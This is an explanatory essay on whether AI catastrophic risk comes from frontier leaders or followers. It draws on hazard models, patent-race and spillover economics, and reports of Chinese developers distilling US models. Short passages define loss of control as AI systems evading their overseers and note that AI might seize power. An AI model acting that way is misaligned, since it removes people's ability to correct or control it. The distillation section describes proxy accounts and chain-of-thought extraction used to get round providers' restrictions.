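# Frontier advances and follower catch-up as sources of AI catastrophic risk

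## The question and the concepts needed to answer it

When a company builds an AI system more capable than any before it, other companies tend to build something similar within months, and the capability then reaches their customers and the public. Researchers who study catastrophic risk from AI disagree about whether most of the danger comes from the developer that acquires a capability first or from the developers and users who acquire it later. Economists have modeled this question, borrowing from older work on patent races. Governments face it in practice when they choose between slowing the most advanced developers and slowing the spread of what those developers have already made.

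People disagree about when the danger begins from an AI system that can help design a pathogen, or that does AI research faster than people can check it. One side says it begins when the first developer finishes training the system, because nobody has handled such a system before and the developer can only guess at its properties. On this view, a competitor's copy six months later changes little, because by then the disaster has either happened or not. The other side worries less about the first developer, because it is a single organisation that a government can inspect and that has a good deal to lose. They think the danger begins when twenty developers have the system and one is careless, or when millions of people have it and one is hostile.

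Policy proposals lean one way or the other. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post by a group that forecasts AI development, deals with the front of the field. The group wants to reduce existential risk by controlling when developers in a given country may build AIs above a set level of capability. Axios' *First look* (2026) described a similar call for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, whose supporters hope to spread the approach to superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, also directs its proposals at frontier research, and makes it a criterion that they should slow the spread of existing capabilities as little as possible. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has argued that one particular follower is the problem: democracies must stay ahead,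 and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. (Anthropic is among the companies in the lead, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion as well.)

### Two kinds of catastrophe

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on a global scale, with millions of deaths or worse. The most extreme case is existential catastrophe, which *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) defines as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare.

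AI could lead to catastrophe through loss of control or misuse. In a loss of control, one or more AI systems operate outside anybody's control, and regaining it is impossible or extremely difficult. This can happen without anyone intending it. It requires a system that can evade its overseers, has some tendency to do so, and is in a setting that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about whether these conditions will ever occur together. In misuse, the system does what its user asks, and the user wants to do harm, for example with a biological weapon or an attack on computer networks. The 2026 expert report summarised by IISD, a sustainable-development institute, classes loss of control as a malfunction, and weapons and cyberattacks as malicious use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, divided the risks more finely in a January 2026 essay that Semafor covered: the AI itself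 might seize power, autocratic states might use it for repression, or individuals might use it to build bioweapons.

The two kinds may well call for different answers. A single copy of an uncontrollable system in one laboratory could be enough for a loss of control, so the number of people with access may hardly matter. A bioweapon attack requires someone with a motive, and the more people have access, the more likely it is that one of them has a motive. Amodei's repressive state falls somewhere between these cases, since it needs only a few people, and who holds the system matters more than how many hold it.

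The economic models are narrower than the public debate on this point. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a catastrophic failure or a loss of control and interprets the danger as misalignment, meaning that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Applying the model's results to bioweapons requires an additional assumption.

### Leaders, followers and the time between them

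The frontier is the highest AI capability that any developer has reached at a given time. The leader is the developer at the frontier, and a follower is a developer that reaches the same capability later. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) formally defines the frontier for two firms as the higher of their two capability levels. The models represent each developer's capability as a single number, but real developers are harder to rank because a company may lead in writing code and trail in biology.

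Diffusion is the spread of a capability from the leader to other developers and users, by any route. The leader may publish its research or lose an engineer to a rival, and thieves may copy its files. A follower may also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The most open route is releasing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall the copies afterwards. Some authors use "diffusion" only for spread between developers, and others use it mostly for adoption by users, so when one calls diffusion dangerous and another calls it a benefit, they may mean different things.

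Saying that a follower is some number of months behind can mean two things. The raw lead is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. If a follower's system in December matches what the leader had in June, the raw lead is six months. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped today. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the two because a follower that relies partly on the leader's discoveries has less and less to copy as it approaches a leader that has stopped, and has to do the rest of the work itself. Gan's scenario, which takes its figures from the AI Futures Project, combines a raw lead of six months with a catch-up time of twelve. Both numbers are judgments that Gan uses as inputs to the model. Nobody has measured a catch-up time directly, because no leader has yet stopped for long enough.

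### Hazard

Most of the models express danger as a hazard: the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Take a hazard of 1 percent a month and let it run for a year. Twelve months at 0.01 add up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, and the probability of a catastrophe in that year is

1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 0.11, or about 11 percent.

The answer is less than 12 percent because a catastrophe can strike in the ninth month only if none struck in the first eight. The correction is tiny when the hazard is low but grows as the hazard rises. A hazard of 10 percent a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 1.2 but a probability of about 70 percent.

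When a hazard changes over time, Trammell and Aschenbrenner replace the 0.12 with the area under the hazard curve. A civilisation can therefore hope to survive indefinitely only if its hazard eventually falls toward zero fast enough for the total area to stay finite. Unlike probabilities, hazards from separate sources can be added. If two laboratories each have a hazard of 1 percent a month, their combined hazard is 2 percent a month, and the probability of a catastrophe over the year is about 21 percent.

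State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability, and it builds up with time. Step hazard is the danger of training a more capable system, and it builds up with each gain in capability. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry that traces the distinction to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, explains state hazard with the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is another year in which it could. Step hazard is more like the danger of pulling the trigger in Russian roulette, where waiting a year first does not change the odds.

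Gan puts both into one expression:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

Here F is the system's capability and "speed" is how fast F is rising. The term h(F) is the state hazard at that capability, k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both. If we ignore S, a developer that crosses the same stretch of capability twice as fast doubles its step hazard per month but halves the number of months, so its total step hazard stays the same. Its state hazard per month does not depend on speed, so its total state hazard halves. On these assumptions, going slower never reduces the total hazard, and it increases the total wherever there is any state hazard.

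Delay can be worthwhile if it produces safety knowledge. In a hypothetical case, a developer faces a state hazard of 0.5 percent a month for six months and then takes a step with a cumulative hazard of 0.10. The total is 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.13. If the developer waits twelve months instead and learns nothing, the total rises to 0.16. If the extra six months of safety research halve the hazard of the step, the total is 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11. Whether delay reduces the total therefore depends heavily on how much a developer learns per month, and Gan's figure for that is also assumed.

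Researchers also have not agreed on which kind of hazard AI carries. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it. Once both firms in their model stop developing it, the danger ends, and they keep earning money from what they have built. Two months later, the same economists assumed nearly the reverse in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In that model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and a frontier that has moved ahead of it remains dangerous until safety catches up, even if both firms pause. The economists chose each assumption to study a different strategic problem, and neither is based on data.

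### Where danger enters

A modeller also has to decide whether the danger comes from only the most advanced system, from each developer that reaches the dangerous level, or from each person who has access.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model danger that arises only at the frontier. Disaster strikes when the technology crosses an unknown threshold, and only the leader's level determines whether that has happened. A follower adds no direct risk because it reaches only levels the leader has already passed safely. It can still do harm in such a model, but only by giving the leader a reason to hurry.

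The minefield picture fits if the danger is a fact about the technology that one developer discovers for everyone. If the danger instead depends on how each developer trains and guards its own system, the picture fits badly, because a second developer can fail where the first succeeded. Gan takes this second view in the paper on agreements, where the follower's system has its own state and step hazards. Only the follower's own safety knowledge reduces these hazards, and Gan assumes that this knowledge builds up half as fast as the leader's. Both developers take the dangerous step, the leader first and then the less careful follower.

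If each person with access is a source of danger, there are orders of magnitude more sources than if each developer is. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the number of American firms that produce frontier systems at five to ten, while a single popular product can have millions of users. Almost none of these users would attempt mass murder, and most who tried would fail, so the concern is a minute risk per user multiplied by a very large number of users. Leaders can create this danger as well as followers, and do so on the first day they sell their newest system to the public.

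An example with invented figures shows how much the choice matters. A hazard of 1 percent a month could come entirely from the most advanced system, from ten developers at 0.1 percent each, or from a million users at one in a hundred million each. These three accounts can be compared on two events. In the first, an eleventh developer catches up and opens its system to a million new people. In the second, the leader trains a stronger system that is twice as dangerous as its old one and keeps it in-house. The example leaves out any danger from the act of training.

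| Danger enters with | Hazard at the start | An eleventh developer catches up | The leader advances in-house |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the most advanced system only | 1% a month | 1% | 2% |
| each developer | 1% a month | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| each person with access | 1% a month | 2% | 1% |

Much of the disagreement comes from this choice. Two people can agree on the present hazard and on how fast followers catch up, yet reach opposite conclusions about the marginal risk of a release, which is total risk with the release minus total risk without it. All three can also hold at once, in unknown proportions that may differ between loss of control and misuse.

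In Gan's baseline, the danger from both countries ends when the first of them reaches the final level of capability. Gan is explicit that this is an assumption, not a result. It holds only if the winner does something with its finished system, such as a defensive intervention, that makes everybody else's systems safe or stops them from being built. Under the alternative rule, the follower remains dangerous until it reaches the final level itself.

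## What patent race and research spillover models say about leaders and followers

Economists worked out much of the theory of leaders and followers around 1980, when they studied patent races. In a patent race, several firms try to make the same invention. The first to succeed wins a prize, typically the profits from a patent, and the others get little or nothing. The economists wanted to know whether more competitors mean more research, and whether a firm that has fallen behind keeps trying. Their models don't include catastrophes, but they bear on AI risk because they describe how much faster a field moves when a follower is chasing the leader, and under what conditions the follower gives up.

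### Races without memory

The simplest model comes from Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*. Each firm makes one decision, at the start, about how much to spend. Spending buys a success rate x, which is a hazard in the sense explained above, except that the event is an invention instead of a catastrophe. Call the prize V, the discount rate r, and the cost of a success rate c(x). In the notation of Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, firm i can then expect

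payoff = x_i V / (r + X) − c(x_i)

where X is the sum of all the firms' rates, including firm i's own. The firm's chance of winning is x_i/X, and the expected wait until somebody wins is 1/X. The firm raises its rate until a little more of it costs as much as it adds to the expected prize:

(r + X − x_i) V / (r + X)² = c′(x_i)

The race is in equilibrium when this condition holds for every firm. *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980) uses a similar model but assumes that each firm ignores its own effect on X, which simplifies the condition to V/(r + X) = c′(x_i).

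In Loury's model, each existing firm cuts its effort when another identical firm joins, because its chance of winning has dropped. Together, these cuts are smaller than the newcomer's contribution, so the total rate rises and the first success comes earlier.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed one assumption and reversed half of this result. Their firms pay for research as they go, and stop paying when somebody wins. Apart from any fixed cost of entry, the payoff becomes (x_i V − c(x_i)) / (r + X). Call that payoff W_i. The equilibrium condition is now

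c′(x_i) = V − W_i

A firm that succeeds gains V but ends a race that was worth W_i to it, so its net gain from success is V − W_i. A new rival reduces W_i, which increases that net gain and leads every firm to work harder.

An invented case shows both effects. Let the prize be 4 and the cost x²/2, and ignore discounting.

| When firms pay | Each firm's rate, two firms | Each firm's rate, three firms | Expected wait, two firms | Expected wait, three firms |
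| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All at the start (Loury) | 1.00 a year | 0.94 a year | 6.0 months | 4.2 months |
| Until somebody wins (Lee and Wilde) | 2.67 a year | 3.20 a year | 2.3 months | 1.3 months |

Only comparisons along a row are meaningful, because the same formula represents a single payment in Loury's model and a yearly payment in Lee and Wilde's. AI developers spend in both ways, building data centers in advance and paying for researchers and electricity as they go. Vickers tried to combine the two models, treating equipment as an initial cost and researchers as a running cost, but could not establish whether each firm's spending rises or falls when a rival joins.

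Adding even a weak rival shortens the expected wait for the first success. Suppose the leader succeeds at a rate of 0.9 a year and the follower at 0.1. Alone, the leader would take 1/0.9 = 1.11 years on average. With both in the race, the combined rate is 1.0, so the expected wait is one year. The follower therefore brings the expected first success forward by 0.11 years, or about 40 days, even if the leader does not react. The whole gain comes from the one race in ten that the follower wins, in which the leader would have needed another 1.11 years on average.

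A leader that does react would probably speed up. In Loury's model, when a firm's rivals get stronger, it spends more if its own success rate exceeds their combined rate plus the discount rate, and less otherwise. Identical firms never meet that condition, so they all spend less when another firm joins the race. The leader in this example meets it at any discount rate below 80 percent a year.

The faster firm in these models is a "leader" only in speed, though, because no firm can be ahead. A firm that has searched for three years without success has the same chance of discovery next month as it had in its first. Doraszelski (2003) traces this to the exponential distribution that the models use for the time of discovery. The distribution is memoryless, so the knowledge that a firm has built up has no strategic value. Vickers did not think such models captured races at all.

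### When a follower gives up

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models a race in which a firm's success rate grows with the time it has already spent on research. It assumes that the prize would cover the research costs of one firm, but not those of two firms racing to the end. The firm that starts later then drops out immediately, however small the head start, even if it is only a day behind and would have almost an even chance of winning.

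If both firms carried on, the leader would eventually have enough experience to profit from staying in whatever the follower did. It would reach that point before the follower, which would then expect to lose money by continuing and would quit. The follower can foresee this on the first day, so it has no reason to spend anything. The result is called ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity.

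The argument fails if the follower can get ahead. If the invention takes two stages and the breakthrough in the first comes at random, a less experienced firm may get lucky and make it first, and the former leader may then be the one to quit. A follower can also overtake the leader by secretly speeding up its research before the leader notices.

In Fudenberg and colleagues' model of the secrecy case, a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one in each period. It knows where its rival stood at the end of the last period, but not what the rival is doing now. Two firms that are level and near the finish both take two steps per period. A firm two or more steps behind gives up, and the leader then finishes at the cheaper pace of one step per period.

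When the gap is one step, both firms randomize. Suppose the prize is 10, walking one step costs 1, sprinting two steps costs 3, and the leader is one step from the finish. If the leader always walked, the follower would sprint and force a tie, which a coin toss decides. If the leader always sprinted, the follower would quit, and the leader would have spent 2 more than it needed to win. In equilibrium the leader walks with probability 0.6, and the follower quits with probability 0.6 and otherwise sprints. The follower gets the patent 12 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.6 × ½), and its average winnings just cover its costs. As the delay in seeing the rival's progress shrinks toward zero, the follower quits at any gap, however small.

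*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) describes a race without luck or secrecy. The players take turns and see everything, and the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. If the rival affects the winner's behavior at all, it does so only in the first stage. Who wins depends on each player's distance from the finish, how much it values the prize, how heavily it discounts the future and how efficiently it makes progress. A firm that values the prize highly enough can therefore deter one that is closer to the finish. In his thesis, Vickers also described a race in which one player does not want the prize and only wants to keep it from the other, and found that this motive gives that player a strategic advantage. A government that fears a rival's AI more than it wants its own may be in a similar position.

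### Why effort peaks when rivals are close

Few real competitors quit at the start of a race. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers restored uncertainty to their race model. In this version, the follower can stay in the race, but the leader makes more effort, and efforts rise as the gap narrows.

Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, reached much the same result with a small extension of Lee and Wilde's model that makes the reasons easier to see. In the extended model, research has two equally hard stages, and each firm knows immediately when the other has finished one. As before, each firm increases its effort until the marginal cost equals what it would gain from success. With the earlier figures (a prize of 4, a yearly cost of x²/2 and no discounting), the equilibrium rates of finishing the current stage are as follows.

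| State of the race | Firm A | Firm B | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither has finished the first stage | 1.43 | 1.43 | 2.87 |
| Only A has finished it | 1.52 | 1.00 | 2.52 |
| Both have finished it | 2.67 | 2.67 | 5.33 |

When A pulls ahead, B slows down. Finishing the first stage would have put B in the lead, a position worth 2.48, but now it would only bring B level, which is worth 1.33. If B draws level, both firms speed up sharply, because B is now one success away from the prize and A, having lost its lead, has more to gain by ending the race. Grossman and Shapiro proved that the leader always works harder than the follower and that both speed up when the follower catches up. They could not prove that B always slows down when it falls behind, but B did so in every simulation in which it stayed in the race.

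The follower quits if drawing level is worth less to it than the lowest possible cost per unit of success rate. In this example, a fixed cost of 1 a year for staying in the race is enough to make it quit, because drawing level would then be worth 1.10 and each unit of success rate would cost at least 1.41.

For AI, the jump from 2.52 to 5.33 matters most, because the firms' incentives at a tie are the same however B caught up. Grossman and Shapiro noted that the race intensifies if the leader licenses its first-stage result to the follower. In the example without the fixed cost, the two firms together are worth 2.81 before such a deal and 2.67 after it, so they would not make one. But a follower can steal the result, or hire away the engineer who produced it, without the leader's agreement. Such diffusion speeds up the leader as well as the follower, even though the leader learns nothing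 new from it.

A laboratory experiment reported in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* found the same order of effort. Anonymous pairs of players invested in a race for a prize. Tied players put in the most effort, leaders less and followers the least. Players who started behind also won less often.

A follower that stays in the race may change its research approach as well as its level of effort. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, a two-stage model from 1987, the follower is more likely to choose the riskier of two lines of research that take the same effort on average. "Riskier" here means more likely to fail, and the model doesn't include danger to anyone else. A developer that gambles on an untried training method because a proven one would leave it in second place might well take risks with other people's safety too, but that is an extra assumption.

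All these races have a single prize, whereas AI developers compete for one model after another, and the winner of one round enters the next with a product to protect. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of competition and innovation, explains Kenneth Arrow's argument that this weakens the winner's incentive to innovate. If a monopolist earns 6 from its old technology and would earn 10 from a new one, it gains only 4 by inventing it. An outsider with no existing profit gains 10, provided the new technology makes the old one obsolete. Vickers discusses an opposing argument by Richard Gilbert and David Newbery that the monopolist may be willing to outbid the outsider because losing would mean sharing its market. In Vickers's own model of successive races, fierce competition for customers can make one firm increasingly dominant, while milder competition can lead to firms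 overtaking each other in turn.

### When research spills over

Except in the licensing case, the followers described so far learn nothing from the leader. Models of spillovers let part of each firm's research reach the other without payment. With two firms, the usual form is

effective research of firm i = x_i + βx_j

where x is now an amount of research, not a success rate, and β is a fraction between 0 and 1. Spence (1984), in *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance*, showed that β has two opposing effects. A firm whose research also helps its competitors has a weaker incentive to invest, but each unit of research does more for the industry. If two firms would each do 10 units without spillovers, and β is one half, they end up with less effective research only if the weaker incentive makes each cut its own work by more than a third. At exactly a third, each does 6.67 units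 and receives 3.33 from the other, which gets it back to 10.

Whether the firms would do more research if they cooperated also depends on β. In the model of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, two firms do research that lowers their production costs and then decide how much to sell. With the straight-line demand curve they assumed, a firm's sales respond twice as strongly to a cut in its own costs as to a cut in its competitor's, and in the opposite direction. One unit of research by firm A lowers A's cost by 1 and B's cost by β. B's sales therefore change in proportion to

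2β − 1

which is negative when β is below one half and positive when it is above. Competing firms ignore this effect on each other. Firms that set their research jointly, to maximise their combined profit, take it into account, so they do less research than competitors would when β is below one half and more when it is above. The exact threshold depends on the assumptions about demand and costs, but the direction matters for AI. If most of what one laboratory discovers soon reaches the others, an agreement between them to coordinate research for profit could speed it up.

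However, Cohen and Levinthal (1989) argued in *Innovation and Learning* that a firm needs research of its own to understand and apply what others have found, an ability they called absorptive capacity. A published training method is of little use to a company with nobody who can run it. The formula can represent this by multiplying β by a fraction that grows with x_i. Spillovers can then encourage research, because a follower that does more of its own also learns more from the leader. In the experiment mentioned above, players who had received a spillover in the previous round invested significantly more in the next.

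Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, measured how much companies gain and lose from each other's research. A competitor's research can help a company by giving it ideas and hurt it by taking its customers. To separate these effects, they compared the fields in which American companies patented and the industries in which they sold, using panel data from 1981 to 2001. Research by companies that patented in the same fields raised a company's productivity and market value, while research by companies that sold in the same industries lowered its market value. The gains were much larger than the losses. They estimated that additional research returned about 55 percent to society and 21 percent to the company that paid for it.

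Aghion and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, studied British companies between 1973 and 1994 and found that patenting was highest in industries with intermediate levels of competition. They explained this with the same two forces as in the race models. When firms are level, tougher competition lowers their profits, so each has more to gain from taking the lead. Tougher competition also lowers the profits that a firm well behind would earn by catching up, so it tries less hard to do so. Patenting rose and fell more steeply with competition in industries where firms were technologically close.

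Both studies cover ordinary industries over decades, so their numbers do not transfer to a handful of AI laboratories. But the studies suggest that spillovers and the extra effort close rivals make are large enough to detect in real companies.

### What carries over to AI

The prediction that followers give up applies poorly to AI because it relies on a prize that only one firm can win. Gilbert points out that patents give little protection in many industries, and an AI developer that arrives second can still sell its system. If it can copy the leader, it also has less research to pay for. Both advantages give a developer that is far behind more reason to stay in the race. The prediction that close rivals work hardest should apply better, since it requires only that catching up or pulling ahead changes what a firm earns.

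In these models, the effect of openness on a race depends on how much developers share. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, the leader licenses one intermediate result but only one firm wins the final prize, so sharing makes the race fiercer. In Gan's model, AI laboratories publish every capability finding immediately, so none can get ahead, and they slow down because they have nothing to race for. Real diffusion is partial and late, so it looks more like Grossman and Shapiro's case than Gan's idealized one, though a steady flow of leaks would also reduce what a leader gains from each discovery.

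The larger difference is that in patent race models, an earlier invention is worth more than a later one. Loury found that firms invest more than is best for society, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz found that research can be too fast, but the loss they had in mind was duplicated or wasted effort. As Fudenberg and Koh point out, research in the classical models does not create a common hazard of disaster. With such a hazard, a shorter wait leaves less time for safety research before the first dangerous system exists. In the worked example, the follower shortens the average wait by 40 days. If the leader does not react, all of that lost time comes from the one race in ten that the follower wins. If the leader speeds up, safety research also loses time in the other nine.

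It also begins to matter who wins. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first success has a 2 percent chance of causing catastrophe if the leader achieves it and a 10 percent chance if a more careless follower does. If the follower has a 10 percent chance of winning, its entry raises the risk from 2 percent to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 percent, before counting the lost time. This calculation stops at the first success, as a patent race does. But an AI follower that loses still builds its own system, so in the 90 percent of cases where the leader wins, the follower's 10 percent risk of catastrophe may still lie ahead.

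## How fast followers catch up

The patent race models take the amount of research that reaches a follower as given. For AI, researchers and governments have tried to estimate how much reaches followers and how soon, using benchmark scores, expert judgment and the accusations companies make against each other. By most public measures, the best open-weight models match what the leader was selling three to seven months earlier. This lag doesn't show how long their developers would need to catch up if the leader stopped, because a follower that copies most of its progress would slow down, while one that relies on its own research would continue much as before.

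### How a capability reaches other developers

Published research is the most open way for followers to catch up. When a developer describes a training method that worked, followers can avoid repeating the experiments that failed. Employees who change companies bring much of the knowledge that papers leave out, such as which mixtures of training data a laboratory tried and abandoned. Most of these moves are lawful, but in 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets.

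A trained model is a set of files, so a thief who copies them immediately gets its full capability without paying for the training. The AI Futures Project considers American companies far from secure against a hostile state, so Chinese developers might steal superhuman AI right after an American company builds it. A thief wouldn't learn how to build the next model from the files, but might from stolen algorithms.

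An open-weight release gives everyone the weights that a thief would otherwise have to steal. Other developers can then train the model further instead of paying to train one from scratch.

Followers also make progress independently of the leader. They buy more chips, the chips improve, and followers can eventually afford training runs that only the leader could afford before. Gan's scenario assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling the amount used for research only doubles the pace of progress, so research capacity doubles once a year. This independent progress is not diffusion, because nothing passes from the leader to the follower, but an outsider who sees only a benchmark score can't tell whether diffusion or independent work produced it.

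### The dispute over distillation

To distill a model, a developer sends it many questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents on the practice. In a November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to teams short of computing power because they pay for an expensive answer once and can reuse it many times.

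By February 2026, researchers at the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan were distilling plans, which are more complex than answers. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write plans for dividing programming problems among several AI agents, and trained a smaller model on those plans to organise such work.

American officials allege a far larger operation. In April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In a joint advisory that September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably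 with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests across the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers and resellers so that no single provider would see the whole pattern. The companies also used gray-market proxies called transfer stations to get around geographic restrictions, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of engineers to save money. Some requests were designed to extract a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to unauthorized access and to breaches of the American companies' terms of use.

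Most of the public numbers on distillation come from Anthropic. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, collected them in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to operators affiliated with Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. Nobody outside Anthropic has verified these counts, and they cover different periods. OpenAI and Anthropic also championed the official investigation, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), and both compete with the firms they accuse.

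Even if the counts are right, they are a poor guide to how much capability was transferred through distillation. DeepSeek accounts for about 0.3 percent of the exchanges in Anthropic's figures, yet its R1 model brought China unusually close to the American frontier in January 2025. DeepSeek may have distilled other companies' models more heavily than Anthropic's, may have needed fewer examples, or may have developed most of R1's capability itself.

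China rejected the advisory the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed Chinese AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026), and the ministry urged the United States to stop making unfounded accusations. But according to a US official interviewed by Reuters, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in private talks in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

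The two governments also disagree about how much of the catch-up distillation explains. The same official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, and called distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. SCSP recognizes Chinese engineering gains and notes that benchmark data alone cannot separate them from the gains due to distillation. A better test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data. Only the developers could run this test on their own models, and they have little reason to publish the results.

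The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, concluded from the American account that Chinese developers "can never get ahead of us" because they distill American models. The Shanghai researchers gave a milder warning that relying too much on their own method could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Both are right about the limits of a developer that only imitates. But a developer can use distillation to get near the frontier and then do its own research, and nothing about distillation stops it from overtaking a leader that has paused. How soon it could do so depends on how fast its research progresses.

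### The follower's law of motion

Gan represents the two sources of progress with one equation. Let G be the gap between the leader's capability and the follower's. Each month the follower advances by

speed = a + dG

where a is the progress from its own research and d is the share of the gap that diffusion closes. Diffusion is proportional to the gap because a follower that is far behind has a lot to copy, and one that is nearly level has almost nothing. The term dG covers all knowledge from the frontier, without separating distillation from publications or theft.

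Now suppose that the leader stops. The gap shrinks at the follower's speed, and every point by which it shrinks takes d off that speed. The speed therefore falls by a constant proportion per month, and after t months it is

speed = (a + dG) × e^(−dt)

where G is the gap on the day the leader stopped. When the follower draws level, it has nothing left to copy and its speed is just a. Setting the expression equal to a and solving for t gives

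catch-up time = (1/d) × ln(1 + dG/a)

The raw lead is the time since the leader passed the follower's present level. If the follower was keeping pace before the stop, both developers were advancing at a + dG, so the raw lead is G/(a + dG) months.

In an invented example, the gap is 12 points, the follower's own research adds 0.4 points a month, and diffusion adds 1.6. The follower's speed is 2 points a month, so the raw lead is six months. The value of d is 1.6/12, or about 13 percent a month, and the catch-up time is 7.5 × ln 5, or 12.1 months.

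| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from diffusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The follower takes twelve months to catch up, twice as long as it would have taken at its initial speed. It covers 8.3 points in the first six months and the other 3.7 in the next six. Its own research supplies only 20 percent of its progress on the first day but 40 percent of the whole distance, because that research continues after the gains from copying have ended.

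Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead removes the size of the gap from the calculation. With u = dG/a, the ratio of diffusion to own research on the day the leader stops,

catch-up time / raw lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

When u is close to zero, the ratio is close to 1, since a follower that copies nothing isn't slowed by the leader's stop. The ratio rises steadily with u. Anyone who knows both times can therefore calculate u, and then the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion, which is u/(1 + u).

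Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgment of the gap between the United States and China. The group puts the raw lead at about 4 to 8 months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

| Raw lead | Catch-up time divided by raw lead | u | Share of progress from diffusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 3.0 | 15.8 | 94% |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 3.9 | 80% |
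| 8 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58% |

These percentages are inferred from a judgment, and nobody has measured the share, as Gan acknowledges, so they are not evidence in the distillation dispute. The reasoning is also close to circular. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a year already reflects its belief that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, and the formula turns that belief into a percentage. Somebody who thinks that Chinese developers do most of their own research would have started with a shorter catch-up time and ended with a smaller share.

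The result also depends on how loosely "approximately" is read. If the catch-up time were nine months and the raw lead eight months, the share would be 21 percent. With a raw lead of six months, the share ranges from 58 percent to 94 percent for catch-up times between nine and eighteen months, all of which count as roughly a year.

Gan's full model lets the speed of the follower's own research change over time. Research capacity grows with computing power, and better AI makes research more productive, by a factor of ten over the range of capability in the scenario. Gan sets the strengths of the follower's own research and of diffusion so that the model reproduces a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of twelve months. With these settings, diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start. At the same date and capability,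 the follower's own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's full speed.

Once research accelerates, a follower can catch up in less time than the length of the leader's lead. In Gan's scenario, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, because it is repeating progress that the leader made earlier with fewer chips. Independent work with cheaper computing therefore matters more than its small share of current progress suggests, since followers lose only new advances to copy when a leader stops.

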